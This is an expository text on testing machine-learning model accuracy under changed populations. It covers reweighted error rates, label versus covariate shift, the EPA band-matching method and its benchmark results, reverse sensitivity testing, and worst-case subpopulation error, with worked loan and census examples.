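A's own ICE curve for debt shows that, with the rest of the form unchanged, the model would still predict a refusal if A reduced the debt ratio from 45% to 40%, but would predict an approval at 30%.

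## Testing accuracy under a changed population

Reweighting lets an analyst recalculate a model's error rate for a changed population, such as an older or more educated one, because each observed record keeps its true label. LIME cannot measure how often a model is wrong, because no lender has decided the applications it generates, so they have no true labels. Its fidelity score compares the surrogate with the model f, and a surrogate can match f perfectly even if f is wrong about everyone.

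### Error curves

Bachoc and colleagues define the stressed error rate as

ER = Σ w_i × 1{f(X_i) ≠ Y_i}.

Here f(X_i) is the predicted decision, and 1{...} equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a numerical outcome, such as a house price, the error measure is the square root of the weighted mean squared error.

In the loan table, the model is wrong only about D, so the error rate equals D's weight, which rose to 27% in the older population. The slope formula used for predictions gives the error curve an initial slope of 2/130, or about 1.5 percentage points per year of age. Like the slope for predictions, it measures only an association between age and error.

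Bachoc and colleagues also plotted error curves for their three Adult Income models. In all three, the error rose most clearly with education and working hours, and hours had the larger effect. They explain that people with high incomes usually work long hours, but not everyone who works long hours has a high income. They suggest using such curves to decide how far to trust a prediction for people with particular characteristics.

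Part of the rise in error with education is probably due to income being harder for any model to predict in a highly educated population. About a quarter of the people in Adult Income earn over $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone is wrong about a quarter of the time. At a mean education level of 14, the LightGBM model in Ethik AI's guide gave an average probability of 0.553 of earning over $50,000. If the true share of high earners is similar, even the better constant guess, a high income for everyone, is wrong about 45% of the time. Plotting the error of a constant guess under the same weights would show how much of the rise is due to this.

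### False positives

An error rate adds up two kinds of mistake. In the loan example, a false positive is a predicted refusal for an applicant whom the lender approved. The false positive rate is normally the share of approved applicants who get such a prediction:

Σ w_i × 1{Y_i = 0 and f(X_i) = 1} / Σ w_i × 1{Y_i = 0}.

In an early preprint, Bachoc and colleagues instead divide by the total weight of the predicted refusals, and they use the same formula in the later text that has the journal article's title. This formula gives the share of predicted refusals that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate.

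The two ratios can change very differently under a stress test. Suppose a lender approved 900 applicants and refused 100, and the model predicts refusal for 45 of the approved and 80 of the refused. The usual false positive rate is 45/900, or 5%, while the other ratio divides the same 45 by all 125 predicted refusals, giving 36%. If the test raises the refused applicants' share to one half without changing the model's accuracy within either group, the usual rate stays at 5%, but the other ratio falls to about 6%. Someone who mistook the second ratio for the false positive rate would conclude that the model had become much fairer to creditworthy applicants.

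Bachoc and colleagues plot their ratio against the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model finds), with one point for each stress level, and call the result a ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve keeps the population fixed and varies the probability threshold for predicting a positive, so the two curves are not comparable.

### When the labels change

A stressed error rate predicts the error in a real population only under an assumption about the labels. If the stress test changes only the age distribution, the stressed error is Σ p(v) × e(v), where p(v) is the new share of people aged v and e(v) is the error rate among people of that age in the dataset. Only p(v) changes in this calculation, so the prediction relies on e(v) being the same in the real population.

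Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 10% of 800 applicants under 50 and 20% of 200 applicants who are 50 or older, for an overall error rate of 12%. If half of next year's applicants are 50 or older, reweighting gives an estimated error rate of 15%. But suppose the lender has also started to count expected pensions as income, and now approves many older applicants it would once have refused. The model still reflects the old policy and misclassifies 40% of the older applicants. The real error rate is then 25%, but the estimate remains 15% because all the labels on file come from before the change.

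The estimate can also be wrong without any change in policy. Next year's older applicants may have more debt than those on file, and the model may be less accurate for people with more debt. Adding debt to the constraints can correct this error, but not one caused by a policy change, because a policy change affects only the decisions and the forms look the same as before.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for given inputs unchanged. Under label shift, the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for a given label does not. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. A patient with those symptoms is then more likely to have the disease, so the covariate-shift assumption fails.

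### Matching a population without labels

A lender often has the new application forms long before it knows the outcomes. Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), the band-matching method of Amoukou and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses those forms to choose weights for the old records. Bachoc and colleagues ask what would happen if a mean changed, whereas EPA takes its targets from a population that already exists. Entropic projection weights the old records so that their share in each of ten bands matches that of the new, unlabeled records, for every input and for the outputs of f. EPA then calculates the weighted error of f on the old records, using their true labels.

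For each variable, the calculation needs one multiplier for every band except one. With 24 inputs and the model's output, that makes 25 × 9 = 225 multipliers.

Amoukou and colleagues' example also shows how the error estimate can go wrong. It uses two populations with equal means, one split between −1 and 1 and the other between −2 and 2. Suppose a model predicts "yes" above 1.5, but the correct threshold is 2.5. The model makes no errors in the first population, but it is wrong about everyone with a value of 2, who make up half of the second.

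If the old data contain −2, −1, 1 and 2 in equal numbers, the model is wrong about a quarter of them. The new population contains only −2 and 2. Both means are zero, so reweighting the old data to match the new mean leaves the weights equal and gives an estimated error of 25%. Matching the bands puts practically all the weight on −2 and 2, which gives the correct error of 50%.

The matched quantities should capture every way in which two models of the relevant kind can disagree. For linear models with squared error, the means, squares and products of the inputs are enough. Decision trees would require matching the share of records in every region that any tree could create. This is impossible in practice, so EPA uses bands as an approximation. Bands for single inputs can miss a change in combinations of inputs. For example, if heavy debts shift from young applicants to older ones, the shares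 for age and for debt may both stay the same. Matching the outputs of f helps if the change affects its predictions.

Amoukou and colleagues do not require pure covariate shift. They prove that the gap between the estimated and the true error is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between the reweighted and the new population, and good matching reduces it. The second is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on both populations. If the lender's policy has changed, no single model can be right about both the old and the new decisions, so this term is large. An analyst cannot calculate it without labels from the new population.

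### How well the estimates work

The main test used three data sets: Adult Income; HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications; and NHANES I, a US health survey used to predict death. Amoukou and colleagues split each data set in two on one feature at a time, dividing numeric features at the median and categorical features by separating one category from the rest. The old population was one part plus a random 10% of the other, and the new population was the remaining 90%. This gave 292 covariate shifts.

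A second set of tests, called joint shifts, also set the share of positive labels to 20% in the old data and 50% in the new. A third set used real differences between US states and years in census data from 2014 to 2018. The model was XGBoost throughout. Its error was the average gap between its predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), rather than the share of wrong decisions.

The experiments compared EPA with four other ways to choose weights. The version of kernel mean matching (KMM) tested matches only the means of the features. A domain classifier learns to tell old records from new ones and gives more weight to old records that resemble new ones. SEES estimates how much more common particular feature values and labels have become, using either continuous features (SEES-C) or features grouped into bands (SEES-D). The table gives the average estimation error for shifts that made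 the model considerably worse.

| Method | Covariate shifts, true error up by 0.11 to 0.21 | Joint shifts, up by 0.27 to 0.34 | Census shifts, up by 0.24 to 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| SEES-C | 0.017 | 0.222 | 0.186 |
| SEES-D | 0.044 | 0.235 | 0.163 |
| Domain classifier | 0.026 | 0.249 | 0.167 |
| KMM | 0.111 | 0.310 | not run |

An analyst who reported the old error would be off by the full amount of the rise. For the joint shifts in the table, EPA removed roughly four fifths of that error and SEES-C about a quarter, while KMM did no better than not reweighting the data. KMM's poor results are consistent with the argument against matching means. However, KMM also doesn't favor even weights as EPA does, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

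SEES-C was slightly more accurate than EPA for covariate shifts that raised the error by up to 0.106 (0.012 against 0.014). EPA detected 76.5% of the covariate shifts that made the model worse and gave a false alarm for 5.6% of the others. SEES-D detected slightly more, 79.1%, but gave false alarms for 17.8%. On the census data, EPA detected 97.8% of the harmful shifts, and the domain classifier came second with 83.5%.

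Including 10% of the other part in the old data made the task easier, because there were always some labeled records like the new ones. With a split at the median, about one old record in eleven came from the new population's side. The effective sample size was therefore small but above zero, whereas it could be zero for a lender entering a new market. The results have no error bars, because a full evaluation with tuning took about a week per method.

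EPA can also look for the feature behind a shift. It matches the bands of one feature, or a small group of features, to the new population and checks how closely all the features then resemble that population. It repeats this for other groups and, among those that do almost equally well, selects the smallest. For covariate shifts that lowered the error by up to 0.075, it identified the feature used for the split 71% of the time, compared with 60% for SEES-C and 29% for SEES-D. For joint shifts that raised the error by 0.15 to 0.21, the figures were 86%, 83% and 23%. When the chosen feature was wrong, it was often strongly correlated with the right one.

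EPA took 4.6 seconds on average to calculate the weights on a laptop, compared with 17 seconds for SEES-D, 238 for KMM and 448 for SEES-C. Only the domain classifier was faster, at 2.4 seconds.

Amoukou and colleagues also used the weights to correct the model by adding decision trees. For joint shifts, this reduced the error on the new population by 6% to 18%, depending on the size of the shift. Adding trees fitted to labeled records from the new population reduced it by 37% to 50%. A sample of new labels is therefore useful even when reweighting is available. It is also the only direct way to check whether the labels still follow the old pattern.

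### Starting from the failure

An analyst can also choose a bad result first and then look for a population that would produce it. *Reverse sensitivity testing* (Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2019) develops such a method for insurers, which needs only one set of simulations. The method finds the smallest reweighting, measured by KL divergence, that makes large losses more likely. The analyst then checks which inputs have changed most.

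One version raises the value-at-risk, the loss that an insurer stays below with a given probability, such as 95%. Suppose losses of $10 million or more occur in 2% of the simulations, and the stress makes $10 million the new 95% value-at-risk. These losses must then occur 5% of the time, so the weight of each of those simulations is multiplied by 2.5 and the weight of each of the others by 0.97. If floods are much more common after reweighting, the insurer's worst losses are closely tied to floods. Pesenti and colleagues distinguish this from the reverse stress tests that regulators use, which start from one particular bad outcome rather than a changed distribution.

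The same calculation works for a model's error rate, which Bachoc and colleagues mention as something one can stress. Raising it from 20% to 50% in the loan table gives D, the one applicant the model gets wrong, a weight of 0.5 and the other four 0.125 each. The mean age rises from 40 to 43.75. In general, the change in a feature's mean equals the change in the error rate times the difference between the feature's averages among wrong and right predictions, here 0.3 × (50 − 37.5) = 3.75. A reverse test of the error rate therefore compares the cases the model gets wrong with those it gets right.

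*Stress Testing with f-divergences* (Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2026) extends both forward and reverse tests to a wider family of measures that includes the KL divergence. It gives special attention to the chi-squared divergence, which equals n/n_eff − 1 for n records that start with equal weights, so minimizing it gives the largest possible effective sample size. For an error rate, the choice of measure makes no difference, because minimizing any strictly convex measure in the family spreads the weight equally within the wrong predictions and within the right ones.

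A reverse test can also measure the distance to failure. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) defines a critical radius, the smallest KL divergence at which a chosen level of stress becomes possible. This would reveal little about a plain error rate, because raising it from 20% to 50% always requires a divergence of 0.22, whichever records the model gets wrong. All models with the same error rate would therefore appear equally robust. The reweighting is also unrealistic, because it weights applicants by whether f is wrong about them, and no real population forms that way.

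### The worst group of a given size

A more useful search selects people by characteristics an analyst can observe. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let the analyst choose these characteristics, Z, and a minimum group size, α. They then find the highest average error in any subpopulation containing at least a share α of the data. No record's weight can exceed 1/α times its original weight, so a model's few worst cases cannot dominate a large group.

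If μ(Z) is the average error among people with characteristics Z, the worst-case error is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the population for whom it is highest. Suppose Z divides the population into four equally large groups with error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, for an overall rate of 15%. The worst-case error is then 30% when α is a quarter and 22.5% when α is a half.

An analyst who cannot settle on a group size can instead set the highest acceptable error and find the smallest α that stays within it. In this example, a limit of 20% gives an α of 62.5%, because the worst 62.5% of people have an average error of exactly 20%. Some groups that contain more than half the population therefore exceed the limit. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better.

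The analyst does not have to list the groups in advance, which matters because errors can be concentrated in particular combinations of characteristics. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found that its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than either characteristic alone would suggest. To cover every racial group among patients aged 50 or over, they would set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

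μ(Z) is unknown, since each record shows one error rather than an average. Li and colleagues train a second model on part of the data to predict the error from Z, then use the rest to estimate the worst-case average. Averaging the second model's highest predictions could exaggerate the worst case, because some of them are high by chance. To correct for this, they add the average of actual minus predicted error across the records with those predictions. But if the second model selects the wrong records, the corrected estimate can be too low.

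The result also depends on the choice of Z. If Z includes every input and the true label, the worst 20% for a model with a 20% error rate consists entirely of its mistakes, so the worst-case error is 100%. If Z is age alone, the search cannot find a problem that affects only older women.

The group size α is a share of the collected data, and the same group's share of the real population may differ. Li and colleagues cite more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, in which less than 5% of participants were non-white. A guarantee for groups that make up at least 5% of the data could miss non-white patients altogether. Every accuracy test in this section also depends on who selects the sample, since a company that chooses the records for its own audit can leave out the people for whom its model makes wrong predictions.
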